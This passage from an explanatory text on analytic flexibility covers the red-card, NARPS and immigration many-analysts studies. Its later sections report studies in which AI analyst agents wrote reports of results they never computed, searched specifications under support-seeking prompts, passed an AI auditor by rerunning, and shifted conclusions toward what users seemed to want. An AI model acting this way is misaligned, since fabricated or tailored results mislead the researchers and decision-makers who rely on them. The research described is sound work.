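For most strategies, sample size made little or no difference to the false-positive rate. A researcher who is willing to keep trying analyses will get a false positive about as often with 300 participants per group as with 30. Picking the best of many analyses also inflates the estimated effect, especially in small samples.

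Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that the false-positive rate depends on how many tests a researcher would have been willing to run, which fits with Gelman and Loken's argument. The rate is the same whether the researcher reports the first significant result or runs every test and reports the smallest p-value. Someone who finds significance on the first test, but would otherwise have tried nine more, has a false-positive rate above 5%.

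When Stefan and Schönbrodt chained several strategies together, the later ones raised the false-positive rate by less and less. Excluding outliers raised it by 10 percentage points when used alone, but by only 3.5 after the researcher had tried different ways of filling in missing data, transforming variables and shortening the questionnaire. Simmons and colleagues' rate, by contrast, doubled with the last freedom they added. This is probably because their researcher with all four freedoms can combine every option with every other, which multiplies the number of analyses, whereas Stefan and Schönbrodt's researcher tries one kind of change after another, which only adds to it.

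The difference comes down to effort, as Stefan and Schönbrodt acknowledge. They assume that researchers do not automate the search, know only a few methods for each step, and lose patience. With ten covariates, their simulated researcher runs 19 analyses beyond the original one. There are 1,024 ways to include or leave out ten covariates, but they did not simulate the full set because nobody would work through it without a script. An AI analyst writes scripts anyway, so for an AI these false-positive rates are closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

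## Red cards in football, analysed by 29 human teams and then by AI

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much analysts disagree when none of them is trying to get a significant result. They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not.

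A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match and leaves his team one player short. The rules list the offences, such as violent tackles and fouls meant to deny an opponent a clear chance to score, but the referee often has to judge the player's intent. A referee who expects aggression from dark-skinned players could judge a foul intentional when another referee would think it clumsy.

### The data and the teams

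A sports statistics company supplied data on 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and on the 3,147 referees who had officiated their matches at any point in their careers up to June 2014. Each of the 146,028 rows pairs one player with one referee and lists the number of matches they shared and the cards the referee gave the player. The company had photographs of 1,586 of the players. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from the photographs on a five-point scale, and their scores correlated at 0.92.

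These data leave many choices to the analyst. Players and referees each appear in many rows, so the rows are not independent. The club and league listed for a player are the ones he had when the company compiled the data, although he may have got his red card years earlier at a club in another country. The data don't show how many minutes he played.

Silberzahn and colleagues recruited analysts through Twitter, blogs and word of mouth. Of the 33 teams that submitted a first analysis, 29 finished, with 61 analysts in total. Most of the analysts had a PhD, and 24 had published on methods or statistics. Each team first worked alone. The teams then reviewed one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own analyses. Finally, they read all the reports and argued about them by email.

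The analyses were checked more than most published papers are, and the review round should have pushed the teams towards agreement if it had any effect. The teams also had little reason to p-hack, because they knew everyone else would see their work and nobody needed a significant result to get published.

### What the teams found

The odds ratios, which compare the darkest-skinned players with the lightest-skinned, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Players in these data got a red card in about 4 of every 1,000 games, so the differences are small in absolute terms. If the lightest-skinned players got 4 red cards per 1,000 games, the darkest-skinned would get 5.2 by the median estimate, and 3.6 or 11.6 by the two most extreme estimates.

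Here are seven of the 29 results. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and a result is statistically significant if the interval excludes 1.

| Team | Model | Controls besides games played | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Poisson (for counts), allowing for extra zeros | 2 | 0.89 | 0.49–1.60 | no |
| 10 | multilevel and logistic | 3 | 1.03 | 1.01–1.05 | yes |
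| 1 | linear and logistic | 7 | 1.18 | 0.95–1.41 | no |
| 6 | linear | 6 | 1.28 | 0.77–2.13 | no |
| 30 | logistic (for yes/no outcomes) | 3 | 1.28 | 1.04–1.57 | yes |
| 9 | logistic, mixed-effects | 2 | 1.48 | 1.20–1.84 | yes |
| 27 | Poisson | 1 | 2.93 | 0.11–78.66 | no |

Whether a team's result was statistically significant depended on the width of its interval as well as the size of its estimate, so the split of twenty to nine doesn't separate teams that found a large effect from teams that found a small one. Teams 6 and 30 got the same odds ratio, but only Team 30's was significant, because Team 6's interval was more than twice as wide. Team 10 found almost no effect, yet its result was significant. Team 27 had the largest estimate, but its interval was so wide that it ruled out almost nothing. Some teams reported their effects in other units, and the organisers converted them to odds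 ratios, which may have added some spread to the estimates.

The full range also exaggerates the disagreement. Nineteen of the 29 estimates lie between 1.21 and 1.48. Only two are below 1, and neither is significant.

The teams' methods varied more than their estimates did. They used 21 different combinations of control variables. Every team accounted for the number of games, and 69% controlled for the player's position, but no other control appeared in more than half of the analyses. Eight teams adjusted their standard errors for repeated players or referees, and four of them found a significant effect. Of the 15 that modelled the players or referees directly, 12 found one. Five teams ignored the repetition, which tends to make the standard error too small. Two of these five reported narrow intervals that did not overlap, 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72.

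One analytic choice came to light only when the teams compared results. The leader of Team 10 noticed that controlling for league and club might explain some of the non-significant findings. Ten teams had done this using each player's 2014 league and club, which may not be where he was playing when he received a card. The organisers asked them to rerun their models without league and club and let them choose which version to keep. The published count of twenty teams with a significant result and nine without comes from after that discussion.

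### Expertise, belief and quality

Silberzahn and colleagues checked in several ways whether the better analysts agreed with one another, and found no sign that they did. Such agreement would have let a reader trust those analysts and ignore the rest.

The study's organisers sorted the teams by qualifications, teaching and publications. In the more expert group of nine teams, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and the median odds ratio was 1.39, compared with 1.30. Estimates varied as much among the experts as among the other teams, since a team was typically 0.13 away from its group's median in both groups.

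Prior belief did not explain much either. Before seeing the data, team leaders rated how likely they thought it was that referees favour light-skinned players when giving red cards. These ratings correlated at 0.14 with the final estimates. Beliefs rated again when the teams submitted their final reports correlated at 0.43, which suggests that the analysts changed their minds to fit their results. With only 29 teams, though, the 95% interval around the first correlation runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate effect of prior belief remains possible.

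The study assessed the quality of the analyses in two ways. In the review round, teams rated their confidence in each other's methods without knowing the results. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for higher-rated methods and 1.28 for lower-rated ones, and the odds ratios from higher-rated methods were, if anything, slightly more spread out. Later, two or three analysts who knew the relevant technique checked each analysis for seven statistical problems, such as dropping too many cases. Their scores had almost no correlation with the odds ratios (0.06).

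The second check can show that weak analyses did not tend to give higher or lower estimates, but only the first addresses whether strong analyses agree with one another. Still, these results would not have helped an outsider with one team's report work out whether it was one of the twenty or one of the nine.

The analysts reached a better conclusion together than they had separately. After the discussion, 78% agreed that the link between darker skin and red cards was positive and its cause unknown. They agreed much less that referee bias was the likely cause, averaging 3.4 on a seven-point scale.

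### Did the teams answer the same question?

Two sociologists reanalysed the data in 2021 and blamed the question. "Are dark-skinned players more likely to get red cards?" sounds precise, but from the teams' reports they identified at least four readings of it:

1. A plain comparison. Do dark-skinned players get more red cards, for whatever reason? This needs no control variables.
2. Discrimination. Do referees treat two players differently if the players are alike in everything relevant except skin tone? This needs controls for things like the player's position, since defenders get more red cards.
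3. Prediction. Which variables best explain who gets red cards, and is skin tone one of them?
4. Exploration. What does an unusual method show? Some teams apparently took the crowd as a reason to try something that nobody else would.

The right controls depend on how the research question is read. Six teams controlled for goals scored. A player who gets a red card misses the rest of that match and at least the next one, so red cards reduce goals. An analyst who wants to predict red cards may still control for goals, but one who wants to isolate discrimination should not, because goals are partly a consequence of red cards and controlling for them can bias the estimate.

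The sociologists could not tell reliably which reading of the question every team had used, because most reports described a model without stating the question. They chose the second reading and ran a multiverse analysis of it, varying how age, height, weight, position, club or country, and victories entered the model. This gave 486 specifications. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, and all 486 estimates were above 1. The estimates varied much less than the teams' did, with a standard deviation of 0.06 against 0.45 for the 29 teams.

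This is good evidence that the vague question produced some of the disagreement. It is harder to say how much, partly because the standard deviation of 0.45 is mostly due to two teams. Without their estimates of 2.88 and 2.93, the two largest, it falls to 0.18. It is fairer to say that, without these outliers, fixing the question cut the spread to about a third.

Some of that reduction comes from the reanalysis's design. Its main multiverse used only logistic regression and one way of calculating standard errors, so it left out two choices on which the real teams differed. A single pair of people also prepared the data, and they accept that coding errors and flaws in data preparation would add to the spread among real teams. However, a second reanalysis by other researchers allowed many more functional forms and found a similarly narrow range. Among the ten teams that had clearly taken the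 second reading, the sociologists found a standard deviation of 0.10. This is probably the best support for their view, because it comes from real analysts.

Fixing the question brought the estimates closer together but did much less to make the analyses agree on whether the effect was significant. Of the 486 specifications, 68% were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with 69% among the original teams. The estimates were still near the significance threshold, where a small change in an estimate or its standard error can change whether a result is significant, so a yes-or-no answer depended on the analyst's choices about as much as before.

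The sociologists also doubted the finding itself. They calculated that an unmeasured factor with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would make the effect non-significant, and they named minutes on the pitch as a candidate. They also found that darker-skinned players got fewer yellow cards, which is odd if referees are biased against them. Analysts can therefore agree closely on a result that is wrong.

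They call the original project unrealistic because a real paper would at least have made clear whether its question was descriptive, causal or exploratory. That is a reasonable criticism of the project as a representation of social science, but it applies less to automated systems that answer questions, because users often leave the choice of estimand to the system, as the health service did in the phone-call example.

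### The same data, analysed by AI

If a vague question caused most of the trouble, fixing the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, should help. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, published in March 2026, Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Steven Wu gave AI analysts the red-card data and asked them to estimate the difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card, after adjustment. They let the AI analysts choose what to adjust for. Several of the four readings differ on that choice, so the question was still less precise than the sociologists would have liked.

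The red-card study may be in a language model's training data, and in pilot runs some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data. The researchers therefore added two tasks. In one, agents used data from a recent randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers to test whether the assistance makes tasks take longer. This reversed the direction of the original study's hypothesis. In the other, they used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news show a closer match between their ideology and their views on policy. The survey task was the least likely of the three to have a known answer.

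Four models did the analyses: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Each agent could write and run code for up to an hour and had to report an estimate, a p-value and a verdict. An inconclusive result counted as "not supported".

Even with the estimand fixed, the agents disagreed. On the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, partly because the runs pooled the survey years in different ways. On the red-card data, they differed on whether to use linear or logistic regression, whether and how to cluster the standard errors, and how to treat rare events. The human teams had also differed on most of these choices.

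A second AI, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked every run, because some agents in the pilot had written confident reports of results they never computed. It read the full log of each run, including the code and its output, and scored the run on 13 criteria, such as whether it estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion matched the evidence. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

### Five personas

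Each agent also had one of five personas, short instructions that gave it an attitude before it started. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The last two asked the agent to look for support for the hypothesis, the second more forcefully. The table gives the percentage of runs that the auditor rejected.

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Positive | Support-seeking | Strongly support-seeking |
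|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All four | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The rejection rate hardly differs across the first three columns, then more than doubles. Sonnet's rates in those columns may be low partly because the auditor was the same model. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges have known biases, and they consider how to evaluate such auditors an open problem. In under 1% of runs, an agent got the direction of its own result wrong, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when the effect went the other way. The auditor missed some of these errors, but a simple check of the sign caught them consistently.

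As with the rejections, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher with the strongly support-seeking persona than with the sceptical one, on all three data sets and with all four models. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election surveys, 66 on the programming trial, and in between on the red-card data. The researchers think the gap probably reflects the strength of the real effect in each data set.

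A stated belief had much less effect. On the red-card data and the programming trial, the sceptical and positive personas gave p-values close to those of the neutral one. This is probably because a belief can change the result only by changing the analysis. An agent that expects the hypothesis to be true still loads the data, picks a conventional model and reports the result, though its expectation may influence some close decisions. An agent that searches for support can try many specifications and keep a favourable one.

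This fits the human result, where the team leaders' prior beliefs had little visible connection to their estimates. In both cases, analysts' choices about the data mattered more than their expectations. But the agent with the positive persona was also told to keep to sound practice, so the experiment didn't test a strong belief without that instruction.

### What the auditor could not remove

Dropping the runs that the auditor rejected narrowed the gap between personas. Support rates barely changed for the sceptical, neutral and positive personas, but changed considerably for the two that sought support, especially on the programming trial. The auditor flagged specification searches, which are visible in an agent's log, and exaggerated conclusions much more often in the runs it rejected.

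It could not close the gap because it judged each run separately, and a defensible analysis can pass regardless of why the agent chose it. Even if every passing run is sound, their results together can still lean one way.

Someone could also get past the auditor by rerunning the analysis, since each run took at most an hour. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest persona, so getting one accepted would take 2.3 attempts on average. For Qwen3 Coder, with 84% rejected, it would take about six.

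Better models may make it harder to see when agents choose analyses by their results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes agents that reanalysed employment data. The agents chose each of the four ways to measure employment, and each of the two ways to set up one part of the statistical model, 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant results. Their p-values bunched just below 0.05. Two AI reviewers, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, judged up to 99.5% of these analyses methodologically sound, compared with 86% that passed a similar review in earlier work by Miao, Pritchard and Zou. More of the analyses are now sound, but agents still choose among sound options by their results. *Inference after coding agents* also found that this tendency varies with the AI model and the context, so 12.6 is not necessarily typical.

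### When the agents follow one team's recipe

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents a documented analysis instead of an open brief. It came from Pope and Pope, one of the human teams in the red-card study, and the agents could choose when to deviate from it. Their estimates clustered around the team's original one. The agents still had to settle points that the documentation left open, since some decisions appear only in a team's code, but none of these choices changed the conclusion.

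This is an encouraging result about written specifications, but it comes from a single team that had specified its analysis in detail. Pope and Pope, Team 1 in the original study, used seven control variables, more than any other team. A less detailed description would presumably have left the agents more choices to make.

Team 1 was also one of the nine teams that found no significant effect. Agents that followed its specification closely would tend to reproduce that result, and agents given Team 30's would probably report a significant effect. A documented specification moves the choice from the AI to the person who wrote it. It protects a reader only if that person had not already seen which specification gives which result.

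Bertran and colleagues suggest testing published papers the same way, by giving many agents what a paper documents and seeing how widely their answers vary. The variation would show whether the documentation is enough and, if not, which undocumented choices matter.

### Pressure towards a wanted answer

Nobody knows the true answer to the red-card question. When an agent with a support-seeking persona finds an effect and one with a sceptical persona doesn't, the comparison shows that the persona changed the conclusion, but not which conclusion is closer to the truth.

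Ryan Allen and Aticus Peterson got round this problem in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), a working paper from February, by simulating the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals before and after a merger that affected 18 of them. They built the merger's effect into the data, so they knew the right conclusion. They also made it hard to find by making the effect vary between subgroups and appear with a delay. An analyst who averages over all the subgroups, or looks only at the period just after the merger, can miss part of the effect.

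They gave this task to fourteen models, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with cues about which result was wanted. They define intelligence as how often a model reaches the correct conclusion under the neutral version, and integrity as whether it keeps that conclusion when the cues are added but the data and question stay the same. Unlike the changes an analyst makes in a robustness check, such as using different control variables, the cues give a model no legitimate reason to change its answer.

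The frontier models that did best under neutral conditions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most under pressure, and they shifted away from the true answer in the simulation. Allen and Peterson suggest that an analyst who sees more defensible ways to analyse the data has more chances to pick a convenient one. A more capable model may also be better at guessing what the user hopes to hear, and training on human ratings may have rewarded it for agreeing with users.

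They also consider the opposite view, that a capable analyst should be better at telling evidence from pressure, and note that developers put a lot of work into teaching models to resist manipulation. The results go against this view, but they come from a single simulated task, and the researchers say only that the two qualities "can" trade off.

In a 2026 working paper, Samuel Asher, Janet Malzahn and colleagues studied Claude Code and Codex, agents that people already use for research, in 640 sessions on four papers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* cites their study as a demonstration that models can tailor their conclusions to what the researcher seems to prefer.

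It isn't obvious how to reconcile Allen and Peterson's result with the small effect of the positive persona. Some of the difference could arise because a cue about the wanted result gives the agent a goal, whereas a belief gives it only an expectation. But the positive persona also mentioned that the user needed the analysis for a paper, which is a fairly obvious hint. The models and data also differed, and a merger effect that varies by subgroup and arrives late may offer more places to go wrong.

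The auditor's rejection rates are a rough second check on the trade-off, and the results are mixed. Under the neutral persona, the auditor rejected 5% of runs by Claude Sonnet and 29% by Claude Haiku. Under the strongest pressure, it rejected 48% of Sonnet's runs and 32% of Haiku's, which is the pattern Allen and Peterson describe. Qwen3 Coder does not fit that pattern, because its rejection rate was as high as Haiku's under the neutral persona and by far the highest under pressure, at 84%. A rejected run also doesn't necessarily have a wrong conclusion, and Sonnet may simply be better than Haiku at doing what the user asks.

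## One set of brain scans, analysed by 70 teams

Two of the red-card teams estimated the same odds ratio, 1.28, but only one found it statistically significant. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), which Rotem Botvinik-Nezer of Tel Aviv University and her colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2020, found the same problem on a larger scale. They gave 70 research teams the same set of brain scans and nine yes-or-no questions. Most teams' brain maps showed similar patterns, but the teams split on five of the nine questions.

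### The gambling task

*fMRI data of mixed gambles* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment behind the scans. In the scanner, each volunteer saw 256 gambles with an even chance of winning one amount of money or losing another, and had four seconds to accept or reject each one. Everyone started with 20 Israeli shekels, and at the end the experimenters picked one gamble at random and played it for real money if the volunteer had accepted it.

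People tend to turn down such gambles unless the possible gain is about twice the possible loss, and earlier studies reached different conclusions about why. One from 2007, which offered gains up to twice as large as the losses, found no brain region that became more active as the possible loss grew. Studies that drew gains and losses from the same range pointed to the amygdala, a small structure involved in negative emotion. NARPS ran both versions, one with gains from 10 to 40 shekels and losses from 5 to 20, and the other with both from 5 to 20.

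The organisers dropped nine of the 119 participants under preregistered rules, either because their choices did not depend on both amounts or because they missed too many trials. They lost two more when the software failed. That left 108 people, 54 in each version.

The organisers then recruited 180 researchers in 70 teams and gave them about three months to analyse the scans. In the table, "vmPFC" is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that earlier work had linked to how much people value things. The ventral striatum is a deeper region also linked to value. The last column comes from a prediction market, explained below.

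| | Hypothesis | Group | The teams' answers | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain | doubled gains | divided | 0.81 |
| 2 | the same | equal range | divided | 0.75 |
| 3 | Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain | doubled gains | divided | 0.74 |
| 4 | the same | equal range | divided | 0.79 |
| 5 | vmPFC activity falls as the possible loss grows | doubled gains | over 84% yes | 0.95 |
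| 6 | the same | equal range | divided | 0.81 |
| 7 | Amygdala activity rises with the possible loss | doubled gains | almost 95% no | 0.07 |
| 8 | the same | equal range | almost 95% no | 0.27 |
| 9 | The amygdala's response to losses is stronger in the equal-range group | both | almost 95% no | 0.19 |

The percentages come from *How one experiment can lead to 70 different conclusions* (2020), an article in Vox, Radboud University's magazine. They mean that about 11 of the 70 teams gave the minority answer on hypothesis 5, and about four did on each of the amygdala hypotheses. Someone who picked one team at random would therefore have had about a one-in-six chance of getting the minority answer on hypothesis 5.

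### How a scan becomes a yes or a no

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in the brain while people do a task (Stanford News, 2020). In this experiment the scanner took a picture of the whole brain every second, 1,812 pictures per person. It divided each picture into roughly 700,000 small boxes called voxels, many of them outside the brain. A pipeline is the series of operations that turns these pictures into a result. *The HCP multi-pipeline dataset* (2023) divides pipelines into preprocessing, an analysis of each participant and an analysis of the group. Most teams in the field run their pipelines in one of three software packages, SPM, FSL or AFNI.

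1. Preprocessing. The software lines up the pictures to correct for head movement and warps each brain onto a standard template, so that a given voxel is in the same place in everyone. The analyst decides how much movement makes a person's data unusable.
2. Smoothing. The software replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This reduces noise, so a broad patch of activity stands out more, but it can blur a structure as small as the amygdala into its surroundings.
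3. Model. For each voxel, the analyst fits a regression that predicts the signal from the possible gain, the possible loss and nuisance factors such as movement, then combines the participants. The output is a map with one statistic per voxel, usually a Z-score. A Z-score is roughly the estimate divided by its standard error.
4. Correction for many comparisons. In a brain of 200,000 voxels with no activity at all, a threshold of 0.001 would still pass about 200 voxels by chance. A well-known 2009 study found active spots in a dead salmon this way, and they disappeared after correction. Analysts usually aim for at most a 5% chance of any false positive in the whole map.
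5. Threshold. The analyst sets the height a voxel must reach and often also the number of adjacent voxels that must reach it together. Everything below the line disappears from the picture.
6. Region. If a cluster survives near the edge of the vmPFC, the analyst has to decide whether it lies inside. Anatomists do not all draw that edge in the same place.

Pipelines can diverge without anyone making an unusual choice, because software packages have different defaults. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies? (2015)* lists default smoothing of 8 millimetres in SPM, 5 in FSL and 4 in AFNI. The default threshold a voxel had to pass was p = 0.001 in SPM and 0.01, ten times as lenient, in FSL. The paper also ran 1,000 group comparisons per setting to measure how often a false positive survived correction, and one FSL method stood out for often staying under the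 nominal 5%. An analyst can therefore truthfully say they corrected for multiple comparisons and still have a higher error rate than the one reported.

Williams reports in *Research Teams Reach Different Results From Same Brain-Scan Data* that no two of the 70 teams took the same approach. The NARPS organisers identified the smoothness of a team's maps as a major factor in the varied outcomes. Smoothness depends partly on the scanner, which was the same for every team, and partly on steps such as the second step above. Few readers of a finding about money and emotion would think to ask how many millimetres of smoothing a team chose.

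### One extra term, two different answers

One participating team described how its answers depended on its choice of model in a blog post, *Model-based fMRI giveth and taketh away*. Before looking at the data, the team expected to answer yes to hypotheses 1 to 6. A standard model with gains and losses gave yes on 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The team then added a term estimating how sure the volunteer was about each decision, and the answers to hypotheses 1 and 3 changed to no.

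They calculated that term from the volunteers' choices. If p is the estimated probability that a person accepts a gamble, the term is

p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is −1 for a coin-flip decision and close to 0 when the person is nearly certain to accept or reject. A gamble with a large gain is often an easy one to accept, so a region that responds to confidence can look as if it responds to money. The team preferred the longer model for this reason and submitted its answers, including three that went against its own expectations.

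Both models are defensible, but they estimate different things. One estimates how activity changes with the possible gain, whatever the reason, while the other estimates how it changes with the gain among decisions made with equal confidence. "Positive effect of gain" could mean either, just as the red-card question could be answered with or without holding a player's position fixed.

### Similar maps and different answers

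The teams also submitted the statistical maps they had produced before applying a threshold. The organisers found that many of these maps correlated strongly with one another, although the teams' final answers varied. Tom Schonberg, one of the study's leaders, called this encouraging and somewhat surprising in American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU-Led International Collaboration*.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, think that readers have taken the wrong lesson from the study. They argue that the thresholding produced most of the apparent disagreement between teams, yet the study is now routinely cited for the claim that brain-imaging results depend on who analyses them. The paper's 42 authors include Thomas Nichols, who also helped lead NARPS.

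They took nine teams' maps for hypothesis 1 and removed all activity below an absolute Z-score of 3. A few of the maps then had similar clusters, and several were nearly empty. When they faded the weaker activity instead of removing it, most of the nine maps showed the same pattern at different strengths. One map was weak everywhere and differed from the rest. An earlier paper by members of the group found mostly similar patterns across all the teams and hypotheses.

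The comparison also shows that teams can disagree even when they use the same threshold. Suppose one team's map has Z-scores of 4, 3.2 and 1 in three voxels, and another's has half of each, or 2, 1.6 and 0.5. The maps are perfectly correlated. At a threshold of 3, the first team has two active voxels and the second has none, so one answers yes and the other no. The threshold produces opposite answers from a difference in strength that arose earlier in the pipeline.

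The high correlations do not resolve the disagreement as completely as *Go Figure* suggests, because correlation ignores overall strength. Two maps can correlate perfectly even if one contains much weaker evidence than the other. The teams also uploaded statistics without the estimates behind them, so a reader cannot tell whether a low Z-score reflects a small effect or a large standard error. Agreement about where activity changes and in which direction is useful to a neuroscientist mapping the brain, but someone who needs to know whether the evidence is strong enough to act on would still have got different answers from different teams.

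Tiny differences in the data can also change yes-or-no results. Taylor and colleagues ran one standard analysis of hypothesis 2 on 47 participants, then removed people one at a time in order of ID number. Removing a single person cut the number of significant clusters by 25% at one step and raised it by 18% at another. One cluster disappeared and later reappeared. The faded maps hardly changed. An analyst with a slightly flexible rule for excluding people who moved their heads could therefore gain or lose a finding by excluding one volunteer, and could reasonably defend either choice.

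Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, combined 55 of the teams' maps into one for each hypothesis. The usual method for pooling Z-scores from separate studies averages them and multiplies by the square root of the number of studies. If all 55 teams found a Z-score of 1, which is weak evidence, the pooled score would be 7.4, which is very strong evidence. But the teams analysed the same brains, so they did not collect 55 times the evidence. To correct for this, the average is divided by its actual standard deviation, which depends on how strongly the teams' results correlate. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of teams, 55 scores of 1 combine to about 1.1.

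This calculation matters for anyone who plans to run an AI analyst 55 times and count the runs that support a hypothesis. It assumes that every pipeline is suitable, which some neuroscientists dispute for NARPS. Ivan Toni of the Donders Centre for Cognitive Neuroimaging told Vox that the differences show that some groups made incorrect assumptions, for example about how to handle noise from head movement. If so, an average would mix good analyses with bad ones, and better training would help more than repeated analysis. Xiangzhen Kong, who worked on one of the 70 analyses, said that no single method is best for data this complex and that the signal in the disputed cases was probably close to the detection limit. A larger sample would help with weak signals. Fred Hasselman, a psychologist who coordinated a large replication project, replied that 108 participants is not small for the field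 and suspected large differences between individuals. But eight of the nine hypotheses concern only one group of 54, which weakens his point.

### What the researchers expected

For the prediction part of the study, researchers traded a contract for each hypothesis in a market. Each contract was worth more if a larger share of teams answered yes, so its closing price can be read as the traders' forecast of that share. Some traders belonged to the analysis teams and others were outside experts.

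Traders ranked the hypotheses in roughly the right order but overestimated how many teams would find each effect. They forecast that 95% of teams would support hypothesis 5, and 84% did. For hypotheses 8 and 9, the closing prices were three to five times the actual share. The largest errors were probably on the five hypotheses that divided the teams, where prices of 0.74 to 0.81 implied that about three quarters of the teams or more would find the effect. Running one pipeline did little to help researchers predict what the other teams would find. Even those who had analysed the data themselves were too optimistic, according to American Friends of Tel Aviv University.

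Earlier publications reporting these effects probably contributed to the optimism. The team that wrote the blog post expected yes on the first six hypotheses because the literature showed strong effects in those regions. Such expectations make a convenient answer harder to catch. An expert who reads an analyst's report that the ventral striatum responds to possible gains is likely to find it unsurprising and move on.

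### When the answerer sets the threshold

An AI system that chooses its own significance threshold can change its verdict without changing its estimates, as some AI agents have done with immigration data. In the phone-call trial, five of the 24 specifications are significant at 0.05 and none at 0.01. An AI could justify a yes with the first threshold or a no with the second, and the numbers it gave the health service would be correct either way. Asking for the estimate and its standard error would expose this and let the reader apply any threshold, just as a faded brain map lets a reader see results just below the threshold.

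Even if an AI fixes the threshold in advance, it could still change the smoothing, the model or the exclusions until the result crossed the threshold. The nine maps cut at the same threshold show how much results can still vary. The AI would also have to fix the earlier steps in advance, and the region if the question names one.

NARPS is weaker evidence of how often this would matter in an ordinary analysis. The phone-call trial has one outcome per specification, and its analysts don't have to correct for 200,000 tests, decide how many adjacent voxels count as a cluster, or draw the edge of a brain region. Most of its readers would also find a threshold other than 0.05 odd, whereas brain imaging has several accepted thresholds. Even within brain imaging, the amount of disagreement varies. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*,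 38 teams analysed data from a method that measures blood oxygen with light, and nearly 80% of them agreed on the results for groups.

Like the red-card teams, the 70 teams were not trying to reach a particular answer, so their disagreement can't show how far one analyst could have shifted the result for a single hypothesis by searching through pipelines for one that supported it.

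## Immigration and support for welfare, analysed by 73 human teams

Teams disagreed in the red-card and brain-scan studies, and the organisers could explain little of the disagreement. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, catalogued every decision that 73 teams made. They expected this catalogue to explain far more of the variation than earlier studies had, but the decisions explained less than 5%.

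### The task

The teams tested the old and influential hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, for example, attributed the difference between North American and European social security systems to the ethnic diversity that immigration brings.

The data came from the International Social Survey Program, which asks people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment support, housing and reducing income differences. The organisers added the share of immigrants in each country's population (the stock) and the net change in that share (the flow). The data covered 31 countries and up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016.

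Such a survey has many respondents, but everyone surveyed in the same country and year has the same immigration figure. There are at most 31 × 5 = 155 combinations of country and year, so the choice of countries and years matters more than one would expect from the number of respondents.

The 73 teams had 161 members, most of whom had taught data analysis. Nearly half came from sociology and a quarter from political science. Each team first reproduced a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had used part of the same data and found no effect of immigration on support for welfare. The team then designed what it considered the ideal test and submitted a plan before running it. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, so nobody needed a significant result to become a co-author.

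### Estimates and verdicts

One team stopped after deciding that the hypothesis could not be tested with the data, and another team's models produced no numerical results. The other 71 teams ran 1,253 models in total, from 1 to 124 per team. Many ran twelve, one for each combination of the six survey questions and two immigration measures.

A little more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. If immigration had no effect and every team had calculated its standard errors correctly, about 2.5% of estimates would be significant in each direction. A single unusual dataset could produce many significant results in the same direction, but it is harder to see how it would produce so many in both.

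Sixteen teams gave separate verdicts for stock and flow, which makes 89 verdicts in all. Of these, 54 (61%) rejected the hypothesis, 23 (26%) supported it, and 12 (13%) called it untestable with these data. (The article prints 28.5% for the 23 supporting verdicts, which is a slip.)

The organisers let each team decide what counted as support. This rule for the verdict is the last of the eight kinds of choices in the first section. Teams used "rejected" for everything from a clear null result to an inconclusive one. The share of a team's tests that backed its verdict explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts, so teams with similar results often reached different conclusions.

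No team chose to change its models or its conclusion after seeing what the others had done, but some had to correct their results when the organisers could not reproduce them from the code.

### Why the recorded choices explained so little

Breznau and colleagues identified 166 decisions, including team traits such as experience and prior beliefs. They set aside 59 that only one or two teams had taken, because a regression cannot separate the effect of such a decision from the effect of the team. They used the other 107 to predict the estimates.

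Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, and a regression splits it into a part that the predictors explain and a remainder. Features of the research design explained 2.6% of the variance, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Breznau and colleagues could not explain 95.2% of the total variance or 82.4% of the variance between teams.

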